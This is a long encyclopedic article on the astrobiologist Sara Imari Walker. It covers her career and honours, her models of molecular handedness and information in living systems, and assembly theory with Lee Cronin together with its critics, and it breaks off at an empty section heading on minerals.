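# Sara Imari Walker: career and work from origin-of-life physics to assembly theory

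## Education, posts and honours

Sara Imari Walker is an American theoretical physicist and astrobiologist. She is a professor at Arizona State University (ASU), where she studies what separates living from non-living matter. Astrobiology is the study of how life begins, how widely it occurs in the universe and how scientists could detect it. Origin-of-life research is the part of that study concerned with the steps by which ordinary chemistry, on the early Earth or elsewhere, became something that copies itself and evolves. Walker came to both fields from physics and aims for a general theory that would hold even for living things made of quite different molecules from ours. She has pursued it through models of molecular handedness, through information theory and, with the Glasgow chemist Leroy (Lee) Cronin, through assembly theory. Assembly theory is a framework for inferring selection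 from the number of steps needed to build an object and the number of copies that exist. Her book *Life as No One Knows It* came out in 2024.

### Training and first posts

Walker's curriculum vitae, hosted by Arizona State University, lists an associate degree in mathematics, science and pre-engineering from Cape Cod Community College, a two-year public college in Massachusetts (2003), and a bachelor's degree in physics from the Florida Institute of Technology (2005). She then went to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire on a five-year stipend and completed a PhD in physics and astronomy in June 2010. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser supervised her thesis on homochirality, the fact that life uses only one of two mirror-image forms of most of its building blocks. Dartmouth also gave her two teaching awards and, in 2009, the Gordon F. Hull Fellowship, a full year's stipend for an outstanding student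 about to finish a doctorate.

In 2010 she turned down a fellowship at the Carnegie Institution's Geophysical Laboratory and instead became a postdoctoral fellow at the Georgia Institute of Technology's Center for Chemical Evolution, where she stayed a year. In 2012 she and the Georgia Tech researchers Martha Grover and Nicholas Hud published a model of how chain molecules on the early Earth might have begun to replicate and so to evolve.

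Walker then moved to Arizona on a NASA postdoctoral fellowship, which she held from 2011 to 2013. The fellowship was part of the NASA Astrobiology Institute, a partnership between NASA and research teams across the United States. ASU was a charter member when the institute began in 1998, according to ASU News' *NASA picks ASU team to guide study of search for life*. At ASU, Walker worked with the physicist Paul Davies, and the two became regular co-authors.

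In 2013 the Santa Fe Institute, an independent centre in New Mexico for the study of complex systems, offered Walker an Omidyar Fellowship, its postdoctoral award. She declined it and became an assistant professor at ASU that year. ASU promoted her to associate professor in 2019.

### Where she works

Her main department, the School of Earth and Space Exploration, is younger and combines more fields than most science departments. It opened in 2006, when ASU's geologists merged with the astronomers from the physics department. The university's president, Michael Crow, had asked the geology faculty for a plan. *Part 3* (2021), the last instalment of ASU News' history of those geologists, includes several of their recollections of how the idea took shape. The founding director, Kip Hodges, wanted geology, planetary science, astronomy, cosmology and some systems engineering in one school. Combining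 them helps in studying planets around other stars, for example, because astronomers find such planets but geologists know how a planet develops.

Walker teaches astrobiology in the school, from introductory courses on habitable worlds to graduate seminars, including one on aliens and AI in 2021. She told the university that year, "The kind of work I do could literally not happen anywhere else." Since 2020, a quarter of her appointment has been in ASU's School of Complex Adaptive Systems.

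In 2016 Walker became deputy director of the Beyond Center for Fundamental Concepts in Science, which Davies directs. Arizona State University describes the centre as "devoted to confronting the big questions of science and philosophy", and Australian Book Review's *Paul Davies* quotes its aim of presenting science as "a key component of our culture". The centre also houses part of Walker's laboratory, since her postdoctoral researchers and visiting scientists hold their posts there.

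Her ties to Santa Fe continued after the refusal of 2013. ASU and the Santa Fe Institute run a joint Center for Biosocial Complex Systems, which studies biological and social systems with many interacting parts. Walker was a fellow of the centre from 2015 and its associate director from 2018. In 2020 the Santa Fe Institute made her an external professor, an affiliate who takes part in its research while holding a main post elsewhere. She has also sat since 2017 on the steering committee of a network of origin-of-life researchers based at the institute, organised a workshop there in December 2019 on information and the transition to life, and recorded four lectures for the institute's online course on life's origins.

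### Her present titles

Walker is now a full professor, though ASU's web pages give her different titles. Her laboratory's page, Arizona State University's *Our Team*, lists her as a professor in both schools and includes doctoral graduates of 2026. Her directory entry, Arizona State University's *Sara Walker*, still lists her as an associate professor. Its course lists run to the autumn of 2026, but its biography is clearly older, since its count of students matches the group of about 2022. Silverberg (2025), in *Origin Story*, a profile for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, calls her a professor, as does NASA's *Rethinking Astrobiology's Biggest Questions About Life Through New Physics*. She must have been promoted between the spring of 2022, when she last updated the CV, and October 2023, when the university's news service was already using the higher title.

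Walker's CV dates her external professorship at the Santa Fe Institute from 2020 to 2023. She compiled the CV in 2022, so the closing date probably marks the end of a fixed term. The institute evidently renewed the appointment, since the 2026 laboratory page still lists her among the institute's external faculty. The institute's own site has two undated versions of her profile. One, *Sara Walker*, lists her only as an external professor, while the other also lists her as a member of the institute's Science Board.

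It is less clear whether she remains associate director of the joint ASU–Santa Fe centre. The directory entry and the Santa Fe profile both list the title, but they also give her old academic rank. The 2026 laboratory page omits the title.

### Honours

In 2021 the International Society for the Study of the Origin of Life gave Walker the Stanley L. Miller Early Career Award, the honour closest to her own subject. The $5,000 prize recognises outstanding early-career contributions to the field and is named after the chemist who, in 1953, made amino acids by passing sparks through a mixture of gases meant to imitate the early atmosphere. The society has more than 500 members in over 20 countries. An unnamed nominator quoted in ASU News' *ASU astrobiologist and physicist receives early career award* (2021) credited Walker with bringing together astrobiology, origin-of-life research and artificial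 life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems. Walker said that when she started out she would never have expected the award to go to theoretical work on what life is, because so few people in the field were doing any. She hoped her award would make things easier for others.

By far the largest sum came from the Schmidt Science Polymaths programme, which gives philanthropic funding to recently tenured scientists who want to move into new areas. ASU News' *Schmidt Science Polymaths Fellowship awarded to ASU Professor Sara Walker* (2023) reported that Walker was one of nine people in her round and that each could receive up to $500,000 a year for five years. Schmidt Sciences' *Six Professors Named Schmidt Science Polymaths* (2024) says the programme is meant to pay for "risky, novel theories that would otherwise be difficult to fund". Walker planned to use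 the money for more practical work than before: data standards for origin-of-life chemistry, algorithms for detecting agency, and the design of sustainable futures for the planet.

Sources give three different dates for the award. The university announced it in October 2023 as part of the 2022–23 round, Schmidt Sciences' *Sara Imari Walker* gives 2023, and the ASU directory lists 2024–2028. The most likely explanation seems to be that Walker was selected in 2023 and funded for the five years from 2024 to 2028.

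Walker was also a 2023–24 fellow of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles organisation that supports work in philosophy, politics and culture. During that year, she extended ideas about life to the scale of whole planets and placed present changes in technology within the long history of evolution, according to the institute's *Sara Walker*. Biographical notes still commonly call her a Berggruen fellow.

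Her essay prizes are much smaller, but they show an interest in the foundations of physics that goes back to her first years in Arizona. The Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research on basic problems in physics and cosmology, runs essay contests on set themes. Walker won a $1,000 fourth prize in 2012 for "Is Life Fundamental?", written for a contest on which assumptions of physics might be wrong. "The Descent of Math", on the connection between physics and mathematics, won a $500 award for out-of-the-box thinking in 2016. She won another $1,000 fourth prize in 2017 for "Bio from Bit".

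In 2019 a team that included Walker and Cronin won $250,000 in a design contest for new approaches to pain and opioid addiction, run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The team proposed using the structures and properties of known opioids to design large sets of new compounds, then breaking each design into steps that Cronin's "Chemputer", a programmable chemical robot, could carry out automatically. They would then test the products to find any that relieved pain without causing addiction. Walker's part was the statistical search through possible molecules, according to ASU News' *ASU astrobiologist and physicist wins NIH challenge prize for innovation* (2019). The collaborators had originally developed the robot to look for chemistry relevant to the origin of life.

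Two further NIH awards followed, of $120,000 in 2020 and $150,000 in 2021. The ASU directory mentions four prizes but names only these three; the fourth may have come from a later stage of the same contest. Bruton (2023) reported in *Jacobs School Researchers Capture ASPIRE Challenge* that the grand prize went to a group from the University at Buffalo, Purdue and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the ASU–Glasgow project as runner-up. The NIH prizes were therefore for a design and progress towards building it, not for a finished drug.

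### The research group and its NASA project

Walker's group has shrunk since the early 2020s. In 2022 it had ten graduate students and four postdoctoral or senior researchers, as well as undergraduates and a few students abroad. The 2026 laboratory page lists three graduate students, one postdoctoral researcher and one visiting researcher, Michael Lachmann, with whom Walker wrote an essay on the definition of life in 2019. Long Now's speaker biography, *Sara Imari Walker*, calls the group "one of the largest international theory groups" in the field, which fitted 2022 better. The group may grow again, as the Beyond Center has advertised for a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory and for one or two people to work jointly for her and Cronin on software, chemical databases and data standards for assembly theory.

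The largest NASA grant the group has led is for a project on what Walker calls planetary systems biochemistry. In November 2020 NASA selected the project's team as one of the first eight in a new programme of interdisciplinary astrobiology research. The grant was worth $1.5 million and was planned to run from May 2021 to April 2023. Hyunju Kim, then a researcher in Walker's group, was deputy leader, and the other members covered geochemistry, microbiology and the atmospheres of planets around other stars, as ASU News' *NASA selects ASU science teams for astrobiology research* (2020) reported.

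Most searches for life look for particular substances that organisms on Earth make, such as amino acids, oxygen or methane. Life elsewhere might make none of them, and some can form without life. Walker told the Santa Fe Institute that "life is not a property of individual molecules" but of a whole system of molecules and reactions. Her team therefore set out to look for statistical patterns in that system, including scaling laws, which describe how one quantity changes with another as a system grows. The researchers planned to treat the Earth's living things, rocks and air as linked networks of reactions, and to find out which features of those networks depend on life. Any such feature could serve as an "agnostic" biosignature, a measurable sign of life that does not assume Earth's biochemistry.

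Chris Kempes, a Santa Fe professor on the team, gave the example of Venus, where astronomers had just reported the gas phosphine. Whether phosphine is evidence of life there depends on what the planet's chemistry would produce without life, and detecting the gas does not show this. An obvious difficulty with the approach is that every pattern the team can measure comes from one planet. Kempes acknowledged a similar difficulty when he said that the mechanism behind a scaling law matters for deciding whether the law is universal. Kempes and Kim were later among Walker's co-authors on a paper about scaling laws in enzyme function in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

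Besides NASA, her large backers include the John Templeton Foundation, a charity that funds research on broad questions in science and religion. It awarded $2.9 million, about a third of it for ASU, for a project with Davies, Cronin and the biologist Kate Adamala on how simple chemistry becomes minimal life. A second Templeton grant, of $1.36 million, ran from 2021 to 2024. The National Science Foundation funded a study of how ant colonies reach collective decisions, which let the group try its measures of information flow on a living system.

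At least twelve people have earned doctorates in Walker's group since 2017. Cole Mathis, who finished in 2018, went to Glasgow for postdoctoral work, returned to the group on a NASA fellowship and is now an assistant professor in the School of Complex Adaptive Systems. Other former members have gone to research posts at Tufts University, the University of Arizona, Carnegie Science and the Earth-Life Science Institute in Tokyo. Some left academic science, including Siyu Zhou, who joined a language-technology team at Microsoft, and John Malloy, who works at OpenEye Scientific, which makes molecular design software.

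### Advisory work and SAGANet

In 2021 Walker joined the advisory board of the Large Interferometer for Exoplanets, a proposed space telescope for studying planets around other stars, and in 2022 she joined that of the Sloan Foundation's Matter-to-Life programme. She has also served since 2021 on the steering committees of two NASA research networks, one on exoplanets and the other on methods of detecting life.

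Walker began working with the public while she was a postdoctoral fellow. In 2011 she co-founded SAGANet, a social and educational website about astrobiology, which she directed until 2015. The site included an online mentoring scheme for students of science and mathematics, and she and her colleagues presented an evaluation of the scheme at a geophysics conference in 2014. From 2013 to 2019 she sat on the board of Blue Marble Space, a non-profit organisation for research and education. Several institutional profiles still list her as a board member.

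## From molecular handedness to information: research with Marcelo Gleiser and Paul Davies

Walker's first research problem was homochirality, life's predominant use of one mirror-image form of its molecules, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA and RNA. Ordinary laboratory synthesis yields both forms in equal amounts. Scientists have wondered about the difference since 1848, when Louis Pasteur separated the two kinds of crystal of a tartaric acid salt. Blackmond (2019), in *Autocatalytic Models for the Origin of Biological Homochirality*, recalls an observation from around 2010 that the field had become "spoilt for choice" among possible explanations.

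### Amplifying a small imbalance

Walker's work at Dartmouth with Gleiser belongs to a family of models that began in 1953, when the physicist Charles Frank proposed that a molecule might promote the production of its own kind and hinder that of its mirror image. Fifty years later P. G. H. Sandars applied the idea to polymers, long chains of repeating units, but his simulations had to begin with some of the longest chains already present. In *An Extended Model for the Evolution of Prebiotic Homochirality*, Gleiser and Walker (2008) instead start with no chains, only a raw material that slowly turns into left-handed and right-handed single units.

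The units then join into chains, which can grow at either end. If a right-handed unit attaches to a left-handed chain, that end stops growing. Chains of a single hand also catalyze the conversion of raw material into units of the same hand. If left-handed units happen to be slightly more common, left-handed chains meet fewer right-handed units, so they grow better and produce still more left-handed units, while right-handed chains stall. The imbalance grows until left-handed units dominate.

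Gleiser and Walker measured the outcome as the difference between the left- and right-handed amounts divided by their sum, so 0 is an even mixture and 1 (or −1) is complete purity. From an initial imbalance of only 0.00001, the pool reached 0.83 when chains were limited to two units and 0.97 when they were limited to five, and it approached 1 when there was no limit.

The mechanism can also fail, because the raw material keeps producing both hands without help from any chain, which dilutes the lead. In the simplest version, with two-unit chains, the imbalance among single units settles at ±√(1 − 4γ), where γ is the rate of unaided production in the model's units. The imbalance shrinks as γ rises and disappears at 0.25. With longer chains, it can persist up to a γ of about 0.71. Gleiser and Walker compared the change to the cooling of a magnet, which has no overall direction when hot but settles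 by chance into one of two directions below a critical temperature.

### Punctuated chirality

Gleiser, Thorarinson and Walker (2008), in *Punctuated Chirality*, asked what happens to such a pool when its surroundings disturb it. The title adapts "punctuated equilibrium", Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould's theory that species stay much the same for long periods and change in short bursts. The simulated pool was shallow and about two metres across. In 38% of trials, left- and right-handed regions formed and reached a near-standstill. The researchers applied random noise of varying strength and duration to 100 pools in this state. Gleiser and Thorarinson had already used noise this way in *Prebiotic Homochirality as a Critical Phenomenon*, where it could represent the heat or pressure of a meteorite impact or volcanic eruption.

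Close to a critical strength, disturbances lasting more than about six weeks pushed a significant share of the pools to a single hand, given the reaction rates that the researchers assumed. Long disturbances could also reverse a pool that was already pure. An early bias from space, for example from polarised light acting on the cloud that formed the solar system, might therefore not have survived the violent conditions of the early Earth. If each planet's handedness depends on its own history of accidents, a large sample of planets should show no overall preference. The idea recurs in *The Chirality Of Life* (2008) and in *Life's Chirality From Prebiotic Environments* (2012), which appeared during Walker's NASA fellowship in Arizona.

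Simulations like these can show that a mechanism works under stated rules and which conditions would defeat it, but not whether the early Earth had molecules that followed those rules. The best-known laboratory reaction with the right features, which Kenso Soai's group reported in 1995, probably has little relevance to early life, as Gleiser and Walker say. The simulated chains are perfectly selective catalysts, and many of the reaction rates are nominal values. Noise is a crude substitute for an eruption, which would change a pool's temperature and chemistry in particular ways. Gleiser and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet described such events quantitatively.

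### Sequences that form and fall apart

A chain can carry information only if the order of its units matters and some orders spread at the expense of others, which handedness alone does not ensure. At Georgia Tech, Walker, Grover and Hud simulated how these conditions might arise before any molecule could copy others (*Universal Sequence Replication, Reversible Polymerization and Early Functional Biopolymers*, 2012).

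The model represents a surface that alternates between dry and wet, as a tidal shore does. It holds a fixed supply of two kinds of unit, and every chain is 20 units long. In the dry phase, loose units join into new sequences, and each existing chain can serve as the template for one copy. In the wet phase, chains drift across the surface and some break up, returning their units to the supply. The model's central assumption is that all sequences copy equally well, so no chain has a built-in advantage.

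The number of chains levelled off, but the sequences kept changing. When chains broke up too quickly, none left copies. When they lasted too long, they tied up the units, and few new sequences appeared. Between these extremes, new sequences could form and some could persist. Chains also gathered in clusters, because units from a broken chain were most likely to end up in another chain nearby.

The researchers then inserted a single chain that could make one of the two units from an unused precursor. Over 25 runs, its lineage reached about twice the average size of lineages without a function and lasted longer. It also survived where units moved too slowly for other lineages to establish themselves. Most of the extra units went into other sequences, which kept the pool diverse. A second useful chain, inserted later, could also establish itself.

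Selection can therefore start in such a pool without a copying enzyme. But the useful function did not evolve in the simulation, and the researchers made the catalyst so efficient that only access to the precursor limited its activity. The model also idealises copying as independent of sequence, although the paper cites experiments with altered or surface-bound molecules that come close to this. The model thus covers what happens to a useful sequence once it exists, but not how likely one is to arise.

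### The algorithmic origins of life

Replication and selection occur in a pool of this kind, but few people would call it alive. In *The Algorithmic Origins of Life*, Walker and Davies (2012) tried to identify what is missing. The *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* published the paper in 2013, and it became the basis of their work together.

They start from the premise that chemistry alone does not distinguish life from nonlife. A different chain molecule could serve the same function as DNA, and the function of a gene or protein depends on the cell around it, so it cannot be determined from the molecule alone. Darwinian evolution does not distinguish life either, since it also applies to computer programs and simple replicating molecules. They compare explaining life by its chemical ingredients to explaining what happens inside a computer by pointing to its silicon and copper.

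Walker and Davies think a better mark of life is that cells keep stored instructions apart from the machinery that carries them out. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out what a machine would need to copy itself: a constructor, a set of instructions and a supervisory unit. The machine must read the instructions to build the new machine, and also copy them without interpreting them to pass them on. Otherwise, the instructions would have to contain a description of themselves, which would contain another description, and so on without end. In a cell, DNA holds part of the instructions, ribosomes build proteins from them, and other enzymes copy the DNA without interpreting it. A crystal also repeats its own pattern, but it has no instructions to read, so Walker and Davies call this "trivial" replication.

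Many researchers think that early life relied on RNA both to store information and to drive reactions. Such life would have had no separation between instructions and machinery, and Walker and Davies therefore judge that the "RNA world", as then understood, falls short of being truly living. They suspect that life needed two kinds of molecule from the start, because instructions would be unreliable if nothing kept them apart from the machinery. This is a good reason to doubt that RNA-only life would have done well, but a weaker reason to deny that it was alive.

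The next premise is that information in a cell acts on matter. The state of the whole cell, including its proteins and the signals it receives, determines which genes are active, and the active genes then change that state. Physicists usually describe systems whose states change under fixed laws, but in a cell the effective rules seem to change along with the state. Walker and Davies conclude that life began with a change in causal organisation, when information gained control over the matter that carried it. They thought of this change as a phase transition, as in the work on handedness, and wanted a quantity that would show how close a chemical system was to it.

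They call this kind of control top-down causation, in which a system's overall state or organisation influences the behaviour of its parts. For instance, mechanical stress on a cell can change which of its genes are active. An obvious objection is that the molecular steps seem to explain this change without any reference to the whole cell, since the stress deforms some molecules, these act on others, and eventually a gene switches on. Walker and Davies do not take a side, saying that for their purposes it does not matter whether information is a fundamental cause or only an effective description of what molecules do.

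That reply saves part of the argument, since living matter could still differ from other matter in how its parts are organised, and the language of information might be the best way to find the difference. The reply does not support the paper's stronger claim that an "abstract and non-physical systemic entity" becomes a causal agent. The review *Origin of Life* also objects that a definition of life as information management is incomplete without a mechanism for that management. Walker and Davies had themselves called this a major unsolved problem. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024), a study of heredity in digital evolution, treats their argument as an important forerunner but notes that it does not identify the kind of formal object the study needs.

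Walker and Davies were bolder in *The "Hard Problem" of Life* (2016). The title borrows from the philosopher David Chalmers, who called explaining subjective experience the hard problem of consciousness. They proposed that the equivalent problem for life is explaining how information can affect the world, and they suspected that known physics would not be enough. The essay became a chapter in *From Matter to Life* (2017), a volume on information and causality that the two edited with the cosmologist George Ellis. A grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported their work from 2013 to 2016.

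### Trying to measure top-down causation

In *Evolutionary Transitions and Top-Down Causation* (2012), Walker, Cisneros and Davies aimed to quantify the influence of a whole on its parts. Their model has 1,000 populations, each of which would fluctuate chaotically if left alone. A coupling strength, ε, sets how closely each population follows the rest. A population's next size is (1 − ε)f + εm, where f is the size its own growth would produce and m is the average of f across all populations. The populations are independent at ε = 0 and all have the same size at ε = 1.

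The researchers measured influence with transfer entropy, which is how much one variable's past improves a prediction of another's next value beyond what the other's own past provides. They calculated it from the average to a single population (top-down) and from that population to the average (bottom-up). At a coupling of 0.2, the populations fell into a loose four-step rhythm and the top-down value became slightly larger than the bottom-up value. The top-down value was also larger in the collective states at higher coupling, except where all the populations moved in unison. In that case both values fell to zero, because the average no longer added any information to a population's own past.

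Walker and colleagues proposed that a similar reversal drove most major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of multicellular organisms, in which once-independent units come to reproduce only as part of a larger whole. *Controversy in Evolutionary Theory* (2018) quotes the hypothesis to support its case for selection at several levels. The simulation is weak evidence for the hypothesis, however, because the equation already makes the average act on every population. Walker's team cited other models in which purely local links produce similar behaviour, but did not run one themselves.

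In *The Informational Architecture Of The Cell*, Walker, Kim and Davies (2015) turned to a harder test, the network of nine proteins that controls cell division in fission yeast. In their model each protein is either on or off, which gives 512 possible states. At each step, a protein switches on if the activating signals it receives are stronger than the inhibiting ones, and off if they are weaker. The researchers compared this network with two sets of random networks. One set had the same total number of links, and the stricter set also matched the number of activating and inhibiting links at each protein.

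The yeast network transferred more information between its proteins than about 95% of the random networks in the stricter set. Much of the excess passed through four proteins that can steer the whole network into the sequence of states for normal division. The researchers had expected an even clearer difference in integrated information, but the yeast network did not differ from the random ones. Integrated information measures the information a network generates as a whole beyond the contributions of its parts, and comes from a theory of consciousness that Walker later examined separately.

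That result was awkward for a theory in which the whole influences its parts. Walker and colleagues suggested that life might be distinguished by how information flows between levels. They added a tenth variable to record whether the network's state was integrated, and found 1.6 times as much information transfer from this variable to the proteins as in the other direction. They had not yet done the same calculation for random networks, so the ratio cannot show that living systems are special. It also does not answer the objection about parts, because the states of the nine proteins in this model completely determine the next state. A tenth variable calculated from those nine can improve a prediction only for someone who does not know the full state, and transfer entropy assumes such partial knowledge.

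### Scaling laws across biochemistry

The group later moved from single models to large datasets. In *Science Advances* in 2019, Hyunju Kim, Walker and colleagues built reaction networks from 8,658 catalogued reactions and 28,146 genomes and metagenomes (the combined DNA of all the organisms in an environmental sample). The diversity and structure of the networks changed with size according to laws that held for individual organisms, ecosystems and the whole biosphere. Random sets of biochemical reactions did not follow the same laws. A network's size and average structure were also enough to predict, with more than 80% accuracy, which of the three domains of life an organism belonged to.

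In the 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the researchers grouped enzymes by the type of reaction they speed up. The data covered 11,955 metagenomes, 11,759 bacteria, 1,282 archaea and 200 eukaryotes, the domain that includes animals and plants. As the total number of enzyme functions rose, the number in each group rose in a regular way. The compounds, reactions and enzyme functions that known organisms share did not explain this pattern. The pattern is therefore a better candidate for a general law, although all these organisms descend from a common ancestor.

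The group also tested whether biochemical networks are "scale-free", as many researchers had claimed. In a scale-free biochemical network, the number of links per molecule follows a power law, so most molecules have few links and a few have very many. In *Scarcity of scale-free topology is universal across biochemical networks*, Smith, Kim and Walker (2021) found that biochemical networks are rarely scale-free. This finding is compatible with the scaling laws because it concerns how links are spread within one network, while the laws compare networks of different sizes.

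### How much depends on the description

Several of the information results depend on the modeller's choices. In the yeast study, the researchers had to decide how many earlier steps to count as a protein's past. The proteins appeared mainly to exchange information when this history was short and mainly to store it when the history was long. Walker and colleagues treat the history's length as a physical property of the network, related to its memory, but the model's rules do not determine that length. They also gave all 512 starting states equal weight, although a healthy dividing cell passes through only a few of them.

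The choice of variable to represent the whole matters just as much. In the simulation of 1,000 populations, a coupling of 0.075 produced clusters whose members behaved alike. The figures for top-down and bottom-up influence stayed nearly equal, and Walker and colleagues concluded that the overall average had not properly captured behavior within the clusters. A different higher-level variable might have led to a different conclusion about the direction of influence.

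Such choices do not always change the result. Smith and colleagues represented biochemical networks in several ways, for example by linking molecules that take part in the same reaction, and reached the same conclusion each time. The problem is more serious for a definition of life, because whether something is alive should not depend on the variables a researcher picks. Walker later tried to avoid this problem with assembly theory, which starts from properties that chemists can measure in a sample.

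## Assembly theory, developed with Lee Cronin

Walker first hoped that information would let scientists measure the change from non-living to living matter. In *Metrology of Complexity and Implications for the Study of the Emergence of Life* (Walker, 2026), she explains that she moved on from this approach because information measures need probabilities, and nobody can assign probabilities to molecules never seen before. Carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and sulphur alone could form an estimated 10^60 different molecules of up to 30 atoms, whereas a standard catalogue of metabolism lists about a thousand small molecules. Walker wanted a quantity that scientists could measure in a laboratory without knowing in advance which molecules mattered.

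### How the collaboration began

The earliest joint paper with Cronin in Walker's CV is "Beyond Prebiotic Chemistry", a two-page essay that *Science* published in 2016. Walker and Cronin criticized origin-of-life research for focusing too narrowly on the molecules of present-day organisms. They also asked how complex a chemical signature must be to count as a sign of life, and suggested looking for objects too complex to form at random.

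Cronin's group in Glasgow developed the first measure, which Stuart Marshall, Alastair Murray and Cronin published in 2017 under the name "pathway complexity". Walker and her postdoctoral researcher Douglas Moore then joined the three to work out the mathematics, which they posted in 2019 as "Quantifying the Pathways to Life Using Assembly Spaces". Judging by the later papers, Cronin's chemists have done most of the laboratory work, while Walker's group has focused on the formal theory and its use in astrobiology. Cole Mathis worked in both groups.

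The first of their two Templeton grants ran from 2018 to 2021. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Cronin's team was to run large numbers of robotic reactors in parallel and vary the starting conditions, while Kate Adamala's team in Minnesota built synthetic cells of increasing complexity. Walker and Davies would combine the results into a "meter" of how likely life was to emerge from given conditions. Walker led the second, on goal-directed outcomes in chemical systems, with Cronin as co-investigator. About half the money went to ASU. The Sloan Foundation (2024) has since given $1.48 million to extend assembly theory to minerals, genomes and proteins and to connect it with thermodynamics.

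### Steps and copies

The assembly index of an object is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. For example, ABRACADABRA has eleven letters, so adding one letter at a time takes ten joins. A shorter route makes ABRA in three joins, adds C, A and D in three more, and then reuses ABRA in one final join, so the index is seven. The same letters in the order ABRACADRBAA contain no repeated pair of adjacent letters, so nothing can be reused and the index is ten.

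For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, and two bonds join by sharing an atom. The amino acids asparagine and tryptophan have indices of 7 and 12, and ATP, which carries energy in cells, has an index of 21. The calculation accounts for the number of bonds each atom can form but not for the rest of chemistry, including temperature and other reaction conditions. A real synthesis may need many more steps, and a molecule with a low index can still be hard to make.

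The second quantity is copy number, the number of identical copies of an object in a sample. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, a *Nature* paper on which Walker and Cronin are the last two authors, combined it with the index in one equation:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of each kind of object, nᵢ is its copy number, N is the total number of objects in the sample, and the sum runs over all kinds. A is the "assembly" of the sample, which the researchers propose as a measure of how much selection was needed to produce the sample.

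Suppose a sample holds ten objects: nine identical objects with an index of 2 and one object with an index of 20. The nine copies contribute e² × 8/10, or about 5.9, to A. The other object contributes nothing, because its copy number minus one is zero. If a second copy of the complex object replaces one of the simple ones, A rises to about 48.5 million. Almost all of A therefore comes from the most complex object that has copies, and an error of one step in that object's index changes the result by a factor of about 2.7.

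*Assembly Spaces* (Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Walker's group, uses nᵢ instead of nᵢ − 1 in the equation and leaves out objects that occur once. This doubles the contribution of an object that occurs twice but makes almost no difference for molecules in detectable amounts (more than about 10,000 copies).

### From copies to selection

Each additional join multiplies the number of things that could be made. If joining happens at random, a fixed supply of material spreads over more and more kinds of object, leaving fewer copies of each. Thousands of identical copies of a very complex molecule therefore suggest that something makes it repeatedly, as an enzyme does, whereas a single copy might be an accident. The enzyme must in turn have come from a process that keeps making enzymes.

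Sharma and colleagues describe this as a balance between how fast new kinds of object appear and how fast existing kinds are copied. If new kinds appear much faster, the result is a tar of many different molecules, as in the formose reaction, a synthesis of sugars. If copying is much faster, simple objects use up the material. Complex objects become abundant only if the two rates are similar and some combinations are favoured over others.

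The researchers illustrated the effect of such a preference by simulating chains of identical units. In one version, two randomly chosen chains joined at each step, while in the other, the newest chain always joined a random one. Over 25 runs of up to 10,000 steps, the second version reached higher assembly indices while making a smaller share of the intermediate chains on the shortest routes to its products. The simulation shows what selection would look like in such data, but not how selection begins, because the researchers put the preference in "by hand", in their words.

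### The test with mass spectrometry

Some of the same researchers had already tested the idea on real samples. In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021) first estimated how complex a molecule could become by chance. They simulated three million branching sets of joining steps, in which some joins were up to 10,000 times as likely as others. At an assembly index between 15 and 20, the chance of forming a particular molecule fell to about one in 10^23. That is roughly one molecule in a mole, the standard unit for amounts of a substance in chemistry, and far too little for any instrument to detect.

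They then needed a way to estimate the index of an unknown molecule. A tandem mass spectrometer selects ions of one mass, breaks them up and records the masses of the fragments. A molecule with many different parts should give many different fragments, while a repetitive one should give few. The researchers measured more than 100 small molecules and peptides (short chains of amino acids) whose indices they had calculated. The number of fragment peaks had a correlation of 0.89 with the index, which was strong enough to estimate the index roughly from the peaks alone.

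The biological samples included *E. coli*, yeast, seawater, beer, whisky and the cancer drug Taxol, which comes from yew trees. For comparison, the team analysed rocks, coal, burnt yeast, a formose mixture and the products of a Miller–Urey spark experiment. It also tested samples without knowing what they were, including a piece of the Murchison meteorite, bay sediment, and biological material about 30,000 and 14 million years old.

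Only samples from living sources gave values above about 15. Some samples from living sources, including the bay sediment and some of the whisky, did not exceed that value, so a low value does not rule out life. These results contradict the statement in the paper's discussion section that the method avoids false negatives. The more important claim is that a high value rules out a non-living origin. The blinded samples make this claim more convincing, but the evidence comes from a small set of non-living mixtures, and a single untested mixture could disprove the claim. The spectrometer also had much higher resolution than those planned for space missions.

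### Is the index a form of data compression?

Hector Zenil, a computer scientist who co-wrote a 2017 paper with Walker and Davies on open-ended evolution, later became one of the theory's main critics. *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (2024), which he wrote with Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, challenges both the method and its classification of molecules as signs of life. The assembly index counts a repeated part only once, much as compression software stores a repeated passage once and refers back to it. The critics conclude that the index is a restricted version of existing methods such as Huffman coding, or a poor approximation to algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. In their view, it adds nothing to the explanation of evolution.

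Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), including Walker and Cronin, replied in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*. They give examples of two strings with the same assembly index but different values on a compression measure, and of two strings with the same compression value but different indices. These examples are enough to show that the index differs from Huffman coding and the other standard compression methods the team examined. They also prove that finding a string's exact index is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast as the strings grow, whereas Huffman coding is quick. This second argument, unlike the examples, depends on the widely believed but unproved assumption that P does not equal NP.

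A short program can generate the first 100 digits of the number e, so a polymer whose units spelled out those digits would have low algorithmic complexity. But there were no computers before life, and chemistry would have had to join the units one after another, much as it would for a random sequence. This is a good reason to prefer the assembly index to algorithmic complexity for estimating what unguided chemistry can do.

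The critics were still right that the assembly index is related to compression measures. Masierak (2026), in *Templated Assembly Theory*, points out that the proof of NP-completeness relies on the smallest grammar problem, a standard problem in compression that involves finding the shortest set of rules that generates a text. Siebert and colleagues now use such grammar algorithms to estimate the index quickly. It is still unclear whether the index detects life better than a compression program would. Kempes and colleagues expect it to make fewer errors because it reflects physical steps, but only a comparison on the same samples could show that.

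### Minerals above the threshold

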